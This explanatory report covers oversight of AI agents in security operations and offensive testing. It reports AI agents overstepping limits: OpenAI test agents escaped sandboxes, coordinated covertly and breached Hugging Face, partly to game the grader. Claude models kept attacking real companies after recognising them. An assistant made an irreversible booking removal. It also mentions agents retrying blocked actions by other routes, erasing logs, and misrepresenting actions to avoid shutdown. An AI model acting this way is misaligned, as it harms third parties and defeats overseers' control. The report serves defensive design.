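Even people who answer the prompts approve many overreaching actions. In the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed actions as they arose approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40%.

A long run of approvals is poor evidence that an agent is reliable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving. A SOC that plans to remove an approval step because analysts approved 98% of requests should first have someone recheck a sample of those approvals.

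Asking for approval more often can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling study, describes a hypothetical guard that sends so many harmless requests that by the three-hundredth the reviewer approves without reading. The reviewer then approves a malicious action that they would have read carefully if they had received only five requests. Attackers could cause this deliberately. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to tire reviewers or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

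### What analysts do at work

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025), the study of 3,090 analyst queries mentioned earlier, is more reassuring. It analysed what 45 analysts at the security company eSentire typed into GPT‑4 between May 2023 and March 2024. Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of the queries, while 31% were about commands. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts prefer to decide for themselves.

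That may be true, but GPT‑4 could give few verdicts because it had no access to eSentire's systems and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. A triage agent, by contrast, gives a verdict whether or not the analyst wants one. The study also did not measure whether GPT‑4's answers were right or improved anyone's decisions. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, plans a follow-up with two years of data and more attention to analysts' experiences, according to its *AI cybersecurity study*.

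At the university SOC, analysts reused the Companion's output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases. Banstola and colleagues estimate that it saved the heaviest users 30% to 50% of their time, based on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work would take manually. The reuse rate does not show how carefully analysts checked the output, because if it was nearly always right, careful and careless analysts would both have reused it. A better test would have been to plant errors in the output and count how many the analysts caught.

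Practitioners gave over-reliance the highest risk rating in almost all of Thurner and colleagues' interviews, and a few admitted that they did not always check a model's output. One SOC manager said that people find the model works well and eventually "they skip the review, because it's easier".

Security experts do not necessarily understand language models. Srikanth, Hasanuzzaman and Meem (2024), in *Evaluating the Usability of LLMs in Threat Intelligence Enrichment*, asked ten participants to rate their own experience from 1 to 5. The median was 4 for threat intelligence but only 2 for language models. The sample was tiny, and analysts have had two more years to get used to these tools. But familiarity may not be enough, since one engineer told Thurner and colleagues about using language models daily without fully understanding them. Someone who knows attackers well may still not expect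 a model to give a convincing reason for a wrong verdict.

*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies and recommends that analysts remain responsible for verification. It also finds that verification is among the least studied parts of investigative work, so the recommendation is based more on doubts about the models than on evidence that people catch the models' errors.

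### Four hundred requests a day

Suppose an agent proposes 400 actions a day and a reviewer spends three minutes on each. That takes 20 hours, or two and a half eight-hour shifts without a break. If 2% of the actions are wrong and reviewers catch half of those, four wrong actions a day still pass:

$$400 \times 0.02 \times (1-0.5) = 4$$

The assumption that reviewers catch half of the wrong proposals is close to Bono's results, where analysts working with the agent's help caught 54% of the false reassurances and 46% of the false accusations. The assumed 2% error rate is more optimistic. About four in five flags from the imaginary agent in the 10,000-alert example were false. If all 400 proposals came from flags like those, about 320 would be wrong, and reviewers who caught half would let about 160 wrong actions pass each day.

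Reviewers also block correct actions. Bono's analysts rejected 12% of the agent's correct "malicious" verdicts. At that rate, they would block about 47 of the 392 correct actions a day while stopping four wrong ones. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) finds the same trade-off in a mathematical model. When analysts reviewed all alerts instead of 12% of them, the false-alarm rate fell from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the share of attacks detected also fell, from 97.1% to 88.5%. The model assumes that analysts recognise 90% of attacks however many alerts they read, so it doesn't account for fatigue.

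### What makes a gate useful

An approval request should name the exact action and target, and state what will change. A request to isolate Dana's laptop, LT‑0417, could state that this will cut one payroll clerk off from the network and that the SOC can reconnect her within minutes. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether an action is recoverable, with stronger warnings if it is not. A request to "run the ransomware playbook" is too vague unless it lists the computers the playbook will isolate.

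The approval should cover only what the reviewer saw. If the model then changes the target to LT‑0471, the harness should ask again. After a refusal, an agent may look for another route to the same goal. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent kept trying a different approach. If an analyst refuses a request to isolate a server, the harness should not let the agent cut it off with a firewall rule instead.

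The raw evidence should appear beside the agent's summary, since the summary may be wrong or may repeat a claim an attacker planted. In Dana's case, the reviewer needs the records of the failed logins, the password-copying program and the open connection. Banstola and colleagues had the Companion attach a screenshot of each lookup, and they believe that being easy to verify did the most to get analysts to use it. However, adding more explanation can increase over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that found this effect, but also found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easier than doing the task alone.

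The same summary reports that people rely less on an AI if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. For important actions, the screen could show the evidence first and hide the agent's verdict until the reviewer has entered their own. Lighter prompts may achieve little. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested ways to make people examine an AI's plan for a writing task. People judged more accurately whether the work contained errors when they saw the plan's assumptions than when they answered "what if" questions. But the effect was small, and showing the assumptions was not significantly better than adding no prompt.

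Each approval request should go to a named person, with a named deputy who has the same authority and access to the evidence. If requests go to a shared inbox, everyone may assume somebody else will answer.

The SOC also needs a rule for approval requests that nobody answers. Approving them all would let an attacker get a harmful action through by flooding the queue, while refusing them all would help an attacker who strikes at night. The rule should therefore depend on the action. After five minutes without an answer, the harness might isolate a staff laptop. For the production server, it might block only connections to unfamiliar outside addresses and phone the deputy.

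Finally, the SOC should test its reviewers with requests it knows are wrong, as Bono did. The harness must prevent these requests from taking effect if a reviewer approves them. A few tests give only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch mistakes. If they catch 10 out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%, while 50 out of 100 would narrow the range to between 40% and 60%.

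Between tests, the SOC can track whether reviewers open the raw evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that a reviewer who stops asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. It recommends rotating people between tasks and not assigning approvals to anyone who benefits from them. For example, a manager who earns a bonus for automating more responses would be a poor choice of approver.

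### Does approval defeat the purpose?

An obvious objection is that approval brings back the delay that automation was supposed to remove. In the staffing example, a single reviewer on duty at all hours would be busy for 20 hours out of 24. If requests arrive at random, *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy and *s* is the length of a review, then

$$\text{average wait} = \frac{u\,s}{2(1-u)} = \frac{(20/24) \times 3}{2 \times (4/24)} = 7.5 \text{ minutes}$$

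The review itself brings the total to 10.5 minutes, which is longer than the 6 minutes that the fastest ransomware group in ReliaQuest's data needed to start spreading. Real attacks also tend to raise many alerts at once, so the queue would be longest during an attack, when speed matters most.

The usual answer is to set limits in advance and have people approve only high-impact actions. Suppose 40 of the 400 actions are high-impact and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each. The reviews take less than seven hours a day, and the other 360 actions go ahead immediately. The extra time might raise the catch rate on high-impact actions from 50% to 80%, though this is more a hope than a measured effect. If it does, the number of wrong high-impact actions that go ahead falls from 0.4 a day to 0.16, or about one every six days. The total number of wrong actions that go ahead rises from 4 a day to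 about 7.4, because nobody checks the low-impact ones. This is worthwhile if those actions really are low-impact, such as isolating a staff laptop for a few minutes.

The high-stakes actions would still take about 12 minutes each, so the agent needs a milder response to use in the meantime. Reviewers can also approve a plan instead of separate steps, which is one of the alternatives the Singapore Consensus lists. For example, an analyst could give a single approval for the agent to isolate, within the next hour, up to fifty computers running a particular encryption program.

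However, people can also set limits badly. In an early sample from the experiment on permission policies, participants who wrote their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who reviewed actions as they arose. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A loose rule lets through every action it covers, so a SOC should test its limits against past cases before relying on them.

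### How junior analysts learn

Tier-1 triage is also where many analysts learn the work. If agents take it over, a SOC may eventually run short of people who can tell when the agents are wrong. Some practitioners in Thurner and colleagues' study thought only experts could reliably spot a model's errors, while others thought models helped junior staff most. One analyst feared that SOCs would produce a generation of analysts unable to work without models.

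These are predictions, but Bono's trial provides some weak evidence that practice matters. Analysts with a year or less of experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the attacks than their colleagues did. Bono suggests this is probably because junior staff spend more of their time sorting reported phishing. If so, senior analysts may also lose the skill when they stop doing the work.

The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees told Thurner and colleagues that a language model that generates training material had made onboarding much faster. But faster onboarding doesn't necessarily mean better learning. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which fluent help from a model left people feeling that they understood a lot when they had learned the least.

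Analysts at the university SOC learned the work before they were offered the Companion. The SOC employs students for one to two years, and Banstola and colleagues offered the tool only to those the managers considered experienced. A company that pays full-time salaries may be less willing to wait, but it could still have junior analysts investigate some alerts by hand.

The best practice alerts for junior analysts may be ones the agent has already closed. If juniors investigate a random sample without seeing the agent's verdict, they get practice and the security operations centre (SOC) gets an independent check for missed attacks. Real attacks are so rare among closed alerts that the SOC would need to add staged ones, or the juniors would learn to assume that every alert is harmless. A senior analyst could then review each disagreement with the junior to work out whether the junior or the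 agent was wrong.

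## How can the damage from a wrong action be limited?

Some wrong actions will get past both the agent and its reviewers, so an organisation also needs limits that still apply when both have misjudged the case. Software outside the model has to enforce these limits, as with limits on authority.

### When a faulty rule flags 8,000 computers

Suppose a company lets its agent isolate any of its 8,000 office computers from the network without approval. A new detection rule wrongly flags a routine browser update as malware and marks every computer as infected. The agent finds the same suspicious file on each computer and requests that all 8,000 be isolated. Without a limit on how many computers the agent can isolate, the whole company could be offline within minutes.

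A cap on actions per hour is meant for this kind of failure, where a mistake repeats faster than people can react. If the harness allows 20 isolations an hour and someone notices and stops the agent after 30 minutes, it will have cut off 10 healthy computers:

$$\text{wrong isolations} = \min(8{,}000,\; 20 \times 0.5) = 10$$

This assumes that the harness spaces the isolations evenly, one every three minutes. If it only counts isolations per hour, all 20 could happen in the first minute. If the count also resets on the hour and the mistake begins at 10:50, the agent could isolate 20 computers at once and another 20 at 11:00. The cap should also cover all the agents and playbooks together, because three agents with separate caps could do three times the damage.

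The same cap slows the response to a real outbreak. The table compares the two costs at different caps, with evenly spaced isolations.

| Isolations allowed per hour | Healthy computers cut off in 30 minutes | Time to isolate 200 infected computers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 hours |
| 100 | 50 | 2 hours |
| 400 | 200 | 30 minutes |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 6 minutes |

The last column is optimistic for the low caps, because a real outbreak would grow in the meantime. If *I* infected computers are still connected and their number would double every *T* hours without any response, then the agent can shrink the outbreak only if

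$$\text{cap per hour} > \frac{I \ln 2}{T}$$

If the number of infected computers doubles every ten minutes, an agent that isolates 20 an hour can contain the outbreak only while fewer than five infected computers are connected. If the outbreak starts with ten, the isolations slow it but don't stop it. About 46 infected computers will be connected after half an hour, compared with 80 without any isolations, and about 337 after an hour, compared with 640.

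A low cap on isolations is therefore reasonable only if a person can raise it quickly. The harness can phone an analyst as soon as requests start to queue, which would happen within minutes in both the faulty-rule case and a real outbreak. The analyst examines a few of the computers, then either stops the agent or raises the cap for the next hour. Phoning an analyst also helps because attackers could use up the cap on purpose by triggering twenty harmless isolations before the real attack.

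### Systems the agent may never touch

A cap is little help if the first computer the agent isolates is the server that handles everyone's logins. An exclusion list prevents this by naming systems the agent may not act on, because even one mistake there would do too much damage. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, recommends such lists among its "hard constraints". Besides login and DNS servers, a SOC should probably list the backups and the computers that hold the agent's logs and the control for stopping it.

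The agent could comply with a simple list and still take an excluded server offline, for instance by disabling the account that the server uses to reach its database. Each tool therefore has to check everything an action would affect against the list. The list also goes out of date whenever someone installs a new server, so the harness should treat any unclassified device as excluded.

When the harness refuses to isolate a server automatically because the server is listed, it should alert a person immediately, since an intruder may still be on that server.

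### The CrowdStrike outage

A trial on a few machines addresses a different failure, in which an action passes every check beforehand but proves harmful in practice. The best-known example did not involve a language-model agent. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent an update to Falcon, its software for detecting attacks on customers' computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the update was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques.

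According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the update contained a pattern that compared 21 pieces of information, but Falcon's software on each computer supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of its data and crashed Windows. A checking program had passed the update because it was also built for 21 pieces. Earlier updates of this type had accepted any value in the 21st position, so they never exposed the problem.

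CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft figures reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024). Withdrawing the update did not repair computers that had already crashed, and staff had to apply the fix by hand on each one unless they could automate it (TechRadar, *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*). About 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update. Customers lost an estimated $10 billion (Euronews, 2025).

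CrowdStrike already released new versions of its Falcon software in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind. It did neither for pattern updates, which it designed for a fast response to new threats. After the crashes, it began sending these updates to a small test group and then to progressively larger groups, known as rings. It waits after each ring to collect data, and can roll the update back before it goes further. If the first ring had contained 1% of the affected machines and crashes there had halted the release, about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

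Customers also gained more control. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes separate update schedules for test systems, workstations and critical machines, and an option to stay on a particular update. Falcon can now also detect when a computer keeps crashing and switch it to a safe mode. Microsoft (2025) requires the security vendors in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the results. However, heise online's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* points out that delaying security updates is also risky.

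An agent could similarly isolate five of the 8,000 computers and then wait. A mistaken isolation is harder to notice than a crash, however, because a healthy computer looks much the same as an infected one once both are offline. A person or a separate tool therefore has to examine the five before the agent continues. Microsoft advises customers to put less valuable machines in the early rings for updates to its Defender security software, and ordinary laptops would be a sensible choice for the first five.

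It makes more sense to require a trial for new detection rules, playbooks and models than to wait after every five isolations, which would be far too slow during a ransomware attack. Once a rule, playbook or model has passed its trial, the agent can use it to act up to the normal cap.

### Wrong responses on record

There seems to be no public account of a language-model agent in a SOC wrongly isolating computers or disabling accounts. This is not very reassuring, because an organisation that makes such a mistake has little reason to announce it. Large vendors have to explain mistakes that affect many customers, so most public accounts involve their older kinds of automation.

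In April 2025, administrators reported that Microsoft's login service, Entra, had locked users out across many organisations. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) describes one lockout first-hand and links it to a new feature that checks for leaked passwords. According to Cyber Security News (2025), Microsoft said it had mistakenly logged some login tokens and cancelled them as a precaution, which set off false alerts about stolen credentials. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* notes that users received conflicting explanations. If Microsoft's explanation is right, one protective action triggered another, which is a good reason to cap such actions across systems.

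Email filters provide more cases. According to Microsoft's notice *EX1227432* (2026), a rule for catching sophisticated phishing quarantined legitimate email from 5 to 12 February. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* (2026) reports that a machine-learning model marked messages from Gmail as spam in May 2025. TechSpot (2026) reported in September that Microsoft's Defender had wrongly flagged links to Google searches.

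Only the Gmail case clearly involved a machine-learning model, so these incidents don't show how often AI makes such mistakes. But a wrong response can take days to undo. The February quarantine went on for more than a week, even though Microsoft was working to fix it.

### Actions that expire

A wrong action can also last because nobody remembers it. An agent might block a supplier's website late on a Friday, and by the time anyone complains, the analyst who handled the case has left. Having actions expire unless somebody renews them limits this harm. If each isolation lasts four hours, the 10 healthy computers in the faulty-rule example will lose at most 40 computer-hours, even if the SOC forgets about them.

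Renewing a computer's isolation should require a person's approval or new evidence. If the agent can renew it just because the original rule still marks the computer as infected, a mistaken isolation can continue indefinitely.

Letting an action expire automatically is dangerous when the action was right, because an intruder can wait for the computer to reconnect. The SOC can let low-risk blocks expire this way, but send an analyst an urgent request when an isolation is due to end. If nobody answers, the decision should depend on the evidence. A computer with a known password-stealing program should stay isolated, while one with a single weak alert can probably reconnect.

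### Why undo is often partial

Before an agent changes anything, the harness can save the previous state, such as the old firewall rule or the folder a message came from. An engineer can then restore it without working out what the agent changed. The saved copy has to be stored where the agent can't change or delete it. IT Security Guru's *Lessons from the PocketOS Incident* (2026) discusses a reported case in which an AI agent deleted a live database and its backups in seconds.

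Saved state helped some organisations after the CrowdStrike outage. Microsoft found that those with recent restore points recovered faster. But restoring a setting or a file does not undo everything that followed from the change:

| Action | What the SOC can restore | What may not return |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating a computer | Its network connection | Unsaved work, or a sale that fell through |
| Disabling an account | The user's access | Hours of work, and whatever others needed from that user |
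| Quarantining email | The message | A deadline that passed before anyone read it |
| Sending a message | Nothing, though a correction can follow | Secrecy, if an intruder read it |
| Deleting a file | The file, if there is a backup | Later changes, and evidence of how an intruder got in |
| Restarting a computer | Its normal services | Evidence that existed only in memory |

When the SOC restores a whole computer from a backup, it may also restore the intruder's way in if the intruder was already there when the backup ran.

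Sometimes no reverse action is available. On 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a case that ABC News had reported the day before. A man's AI assistant had made unapproved changes in a gym-booking system and removed another customer from a waiting list without the man's explicit approval. The assistant could not reverse the removal. The directorate gives this as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user intended.

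The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the agent could not put the stranger back because the gym's software stopped users from booking or joining a waiting list on someone else's behalf. The software did not check who was cancelling, so the agent had been able to remove them. The agent reported that it had made the cancellation as a test, so it found out that the action was irreversible only after removing a real customer.

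The same gap can arise in a SOC, where the permission to disable an account is often separate from the permission to enable one. Giving the agent both would make mistakes quicker to reverse, but it would also let an attacker who manipulates the agent re-enable an account the SOC had disabled. It is usually safer to let the agent only disable accounts and have someone on duty who can enable them. The SOC should test that person's permission on a spare account before the agent goes live.

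### A stop control outside the agent's reach

An agent may keep acting after people realise it is wrong. A stop control should work on the agent's tools, for instance by making the isolation service reject every request from the agent. Typing "stop" into the conversation is unreliable because the model may misread the message or never receive it. The joint guidance also warns that some AI systems misrepresent what they are doing to avoid being shut down.

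In the faulty-rule example, the control also has to clear the queue. If the agent has already submitted all 8,000 requests, a separate program would keep working through them after the model was stopped. And if the isolation service accepts the agent's access token until it expires, even after the token is withdrawn, a 15-minute token could allow five more isolations at the capped rate.

Any analyst on duty should be able to use the control that stops new actions without a manager's permission. Analysts also need a way to reach it, such as a dedicated device on another network, if the agent has isolated their own computers. The control should not automatically reverse earlier actions, since some of the isolated computers may be infected.

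The harness can also stop the agent automatically, for instance when three users report within ten minutes that they were wrongly disconnected. An automatic stop is faster than waiting for a person to react, but an intruder who controls three accounts could use false reports to switch off the defence. The harness should therefore call an analyst whenever it stops the agent.

### Logs the agent cannot edit

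After the mistake, the SOC needs to know which 10 computers to reconnect. If the agent also isolated two infected computers that morning, someone has to tell them apart from the healthy ones. A reliable log should record the rule that triggered each alert, the evidence the model read, the request it made, the tool's reply and the version of the model.

An agent with permission to edit that log could destroy the record by accident or because an attacker persuaded it to. The joint guidance describes a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and has broad access to files. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs. The harness can instead send each entry to a separate system that accepts new records but does not let the agent change old ones.

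The agencies also recommend comparing the agent's reports with system logs. The logs will contain whatever sensitive data the agent read and can become very large. But a SOC that deletes evidence from them to save space may later be unable to explain why the agent wrongly isolated a machine.

### When the agent, its provider or its logs fail

The joint guidance recommends that agents stop and ask a person when they are uncertain, and that systems keep some functions running when something breaks. Stopping is the safe choice for most software, but in a SOC the attacker carries on while the agent is stopped, so someone has to decide beforehand what replaces it.

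If the agent fails, its alerts can go back to the analysts' queue, most serious first, and fixed playbooks can take over a few well-tested responses. The timers that end or renew isolations already in force should run outside the agent, because otherwise its failure could leave healthy computers offline or reconnect infected ones.

The company that provides the model can also have an outage, raise its prices or withdraw access. The Next Web reports that in April, Anthropic cut Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw, the agent software in the gym case, because of the cost of running it. A SOC can keep a second model ready, perhaps a downloadable one on its own computers. But the replacement should start with read-only tools unless the SOC has already tested it with response actions.

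A failure of the logs is harder to handle because the agent may seem to work normally. The harness should generally refuse any action it can't record. An exception may be justified for isolating a staff laptop when there is strong evidence of an active attack, because an intruder might disable the logs to stop the agent from responding. The harness could then save a temporary record elsewhere and apply a much lower cap until the logs return. If the agent also loses its sources of evidence, it should stop closing alerts until they return.

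### Rehearsing the recovery

Steve Sands, a fellow of the Chartered Institute for IT, told Euronews that most organisations relying on Windows "would have had no planning in place" for the CrowdStrike outage. Microsoft now requires the vendors in its programme to test how they respond to incidents, and CrowdStrike reports that it has made its own exercises more frequent and more rigorous. The joint guidance asks organisations that deploy agents to test how they would respond if an attacker took over an agent.

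A SOC can rehearse the faulty-rule case on twenty spare laptops. Without telling the analysts on duty, an engineer adds a rule that marks all the laptops as infected and lets the agent respond under its normal cap. The team records how long people take to notice the problem, stop the agent, identify the affected laptops and reconnect the last one. If people take 50 minutes to notice and stop the agent, the cap of 20 an hour would allow about 17 wrong isolations in a real incident rather than 10. The company would then have to lower the cap, improve the warning or accept the greater damage.

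Other exercises can take away resources the team expects to have. The team might work for an hour without the model provider, or restore a server using only the saved state and a printed list of phone numbers. One exercise should involve a real outbreak in a test network, because a team that practises only false alarms may learn to press the stop button too readily.

### Why a new model should reopen the permissions

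As Zeltser recognises in the matrix, an agent's record with one model is weak evidence of how it will perform with another. In the AIDA tests, the same harness caught nearly all the attacks with one model and very few with another. A newer model will often be better overall but may be worse at a particular task or easier to deceive with planted text.

The CrowdStrike case shows how a good record can mislead. The company had released four updates of the same type without trouble, and it cites those successes as one reason it trusted the fifth. But none of the four updates had tested the 21st position. An agent's record can have a similar gap if the new model uses a tool in a way the old one never did.

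The SOC should keep the model on one version where the provider allows it, and require notice before any change. It can then run the new model beside the old one on the same alerts, without giving the new model access to response tools, and have analysts examine the cases where the two disagree. Analysts should also check a sample where the two agree, because both models can make the same mistake. If the new model makes no wrong proposals in 100 independent cases, its true error rate could still be about 3%.

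After that, the owner of each permission can decide whether to renew it. A cautious owner might first require approval for every isolation by the new model, then let it isolate up to five laptops an hour without approval, and raise the limit back to 20 once the results justify it. The old version should remain available if possible, so that the SOC can switch back. Changes to the agent's instructions or tools can also alter its behaviour and should get a similar review, though a small change may need only a short one.

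## What may an agent do when it tests or attacks systems?

An agent may attack a system only if someone entitled to control that system has agreed, and only by the methods and during the period they agreed to. A tool call that is ordinary work on an authorised computer can be a crime on any other. An offensive agent therefore needs a harness that restricts it to authorised computers, and in several tests in 2026 the harness failed to do so.

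### What the client signs

Suppose Dana's employer wants to know whether an intruder could get from the internet to the payroll server, and hires a security firm whose agent will try. Before the test, the two companies sign a document testers usually call the rules of engagement. A harness can enforce some of the document's terms better than others.

| Term | Example | What the harness can do |
|---|---|---|
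| Written permission | Signed by an officer with the right to control these systems | Refuse to start without it |
| Scope | Two named internet addresses and the staff network behind them | Reject connections to any other address |
| Period | Five nights, from 20:00 to 06:00 | Refuse calls at other times |
| Forbidden methods | No flooding a service with traffic, no deceiving staff, no copying real pay records | Leave out the tools for them |
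| Contacts | One named person at each company, reachable all night | Phone them when the agent asks a question |
| Stopping conditions | A service slows down, a real intruder appears, or the agent touches a system outside the scope | Halt the agent when software can detect the condition |

The ban on deceiving staff is the hardest to enforce, because an agent that can send email at all can send misleading email. Defenders can also phone the contacts to check whether a suspicious login is part of the test.

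The client can give permission only for what it controls. If another company hosts the client's payroll website, the tester also needs that company's agreement, or must at least follow its published rules for tests by customers.

### One scan, two addresses

Suppose the payroll website is at 203.0.113.20, and the next address, 203.0.113.21, belongs to a dental practice that uses the same hosting company. The agent runs a scan that tries a default password and lists the files if the password works. The client paid for this scan of the payroll website, but whoever runs it on the dental practice's address may be committing an offence.

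In the UK, section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access that the person knows is unauthorised. A scan run with that intent doesn't have to succeed to be an offence. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or ten under section 3 if the person intentionally or recklessly impairs a computer's operation.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and obtaining information as a result. It also prohibits attempts. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. A tester with permission to enter the payroll website but not its database would therefore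 probably break the law by opening the database.

A scan that only checks which services respond is less clearly illegal. In 2000, a federal court in Georgia held that one such scan had not broken the US Act, because it did no damage. A tester would be unwise to rely on that ruling for a scan that tries passwords.

Both laws depend on what a person knew or intended, and an agent isn't a person. If a typing error in the scope makes the agent scan the dental practice, the people running the agent may have committed no crime, although the practice could still sue them. They would have a much weaker excuse if they saw an alert about the wrong address and let the agent continue. Courts have had little chance to decide such cases.

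### How far good faith protects a researcher

Researchers working without a contract find many flaws. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act over good-faith security research. The policy covers researchers who are testing, investigating or correcting a flaw, try to avoid harm, and use the findings mainly to improve security, but not those who demand money to keep quiet.

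This policy covers only federal prosecution, so it does not stop state prosecutors from bringing charges or companies from suing. The UK Act, as passed, has no defence for good-faith research. Ministers said in December 2025 that they were looking at adding one.

Getting permission in advance is much safer. Many organisations publish a disclosure policy that lets anyone test certain systems within stated limits, and some pay for what researchers find. An agent can work under such a policy, but its operator has to check that the policy allows automated testing.

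### Finding, proving, exploiting, reporting and repairing

Permission to do one of these things doesn't include the others:

| Act | Example | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Scanning the payroll website, or studying a copy of its software | The website's owner for the scan, and usually nobody for a lawfully obtained copy, subject to its licence |
| Proving it | Running one harmless command to show that the flaw is real | The owner of the computer, which can be the tester's own |
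| Exploiting it | Using the flaw to go on to the payroll server | Whoever controls each system the agent reaches |
| Reporting it | Telling the company that makes the software | Usually nobody, unless a contract makes the finding confidential |
| Changing the code | Adding a repair to the software | The people who maintain it, and then whoever decides to install the new version |

The access that proves a flaw is often the access an attacker wants, so an agent can go from proving the flaw to exploiting it in a single tool call. It is sensible to require approval between those two steps. The agent should also need approval before it changes any code, because a faulty repair can harm everyone who installs it. Anyone can propose a repair to an open-source project, but the maintainers' agreement is valid only if they know what they are accepting and the agent has not lied to them.

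### Where CAI puts the human

The Spanish company Alias Robotics leads the development of CAI (Cybersecurity AI), an open-source toolkit for building agents that attack or defend systems. The guide *CAI Fluency* (Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways for people and agents to share the work, on a scale from level 0 to level 5.

At levels 0 to 2, called automation, a person gives an instruction and the agent carries it out. At levels 2 to 4, called augmentation, the agent suggests options and the person makes the final decision. At levels 4 and 5, called agency, the agent plans and acts independently while a person only oversees it. The guide places CAI's own autonomous system in this last group.

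The scale measures how autonomous an agent is, not what it is authorised to do. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list reconnaissance, including automated scanning, under the least autonomous mode. That seems reasonable for a scan of the client's website, but the scan of the dental practice would be at the same level. Oversight at levels 4 and 5 is also difficult if the agent reaches the wrong computer before the person has read the previous line of output.

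The guide forbids illegal use of CAI, and CAI's designers say they don't encourage unauthorised tampering, but compliance is up to the user. CAI works with more than 300 models, so users can't count on the model to refuse an illegal or unauthorised task. A tester still needs to block out-of-scope addresses at the network level.

### The Hugging Face breach

The most serious failure of 2026 began as a test in OpenAI's research systems. ExploitGym is a set of tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. In July, OpenAI ran it on several models, with the safeguards of its public products reduced or absent. Each agent was authorised to attack its assigned target inside a sandbox, an isolated computer with no open internet access. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the instructions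 clearly limited the agent to one specified flaw.

Instead, agents found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an account on another company's service and took over a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal. Other agents attacked OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

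The isolation was the first limit to fail. All the sandboxes could reach one internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. The agents used it to communicate and to get out of their sandboxes.

OpenAI's response to warnings also failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights this part of the report. An internal team saw the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that it could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the package service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests two days later. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced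 it.

The agents had a strong incentive to look for another way to complete the tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. One paused over this, but another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

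OpenAI describes cheating by looking up solutions as a main motive for the attack. Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work at the evaluation organisation METR and one at Redwood Research, think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic marker worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI also found agents reasoning about the marker, so the two accounts overlap. The outside investigators had six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT‑5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. That model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators say they can't rule out that it misled them.

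### When the internet connection was a mistake

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, that across six of these runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The six runs were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the agent has to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt described everything as a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where to look. However, the internet connection was live because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

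The three models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In four runs, it obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised each time that the company was real, and carried on.
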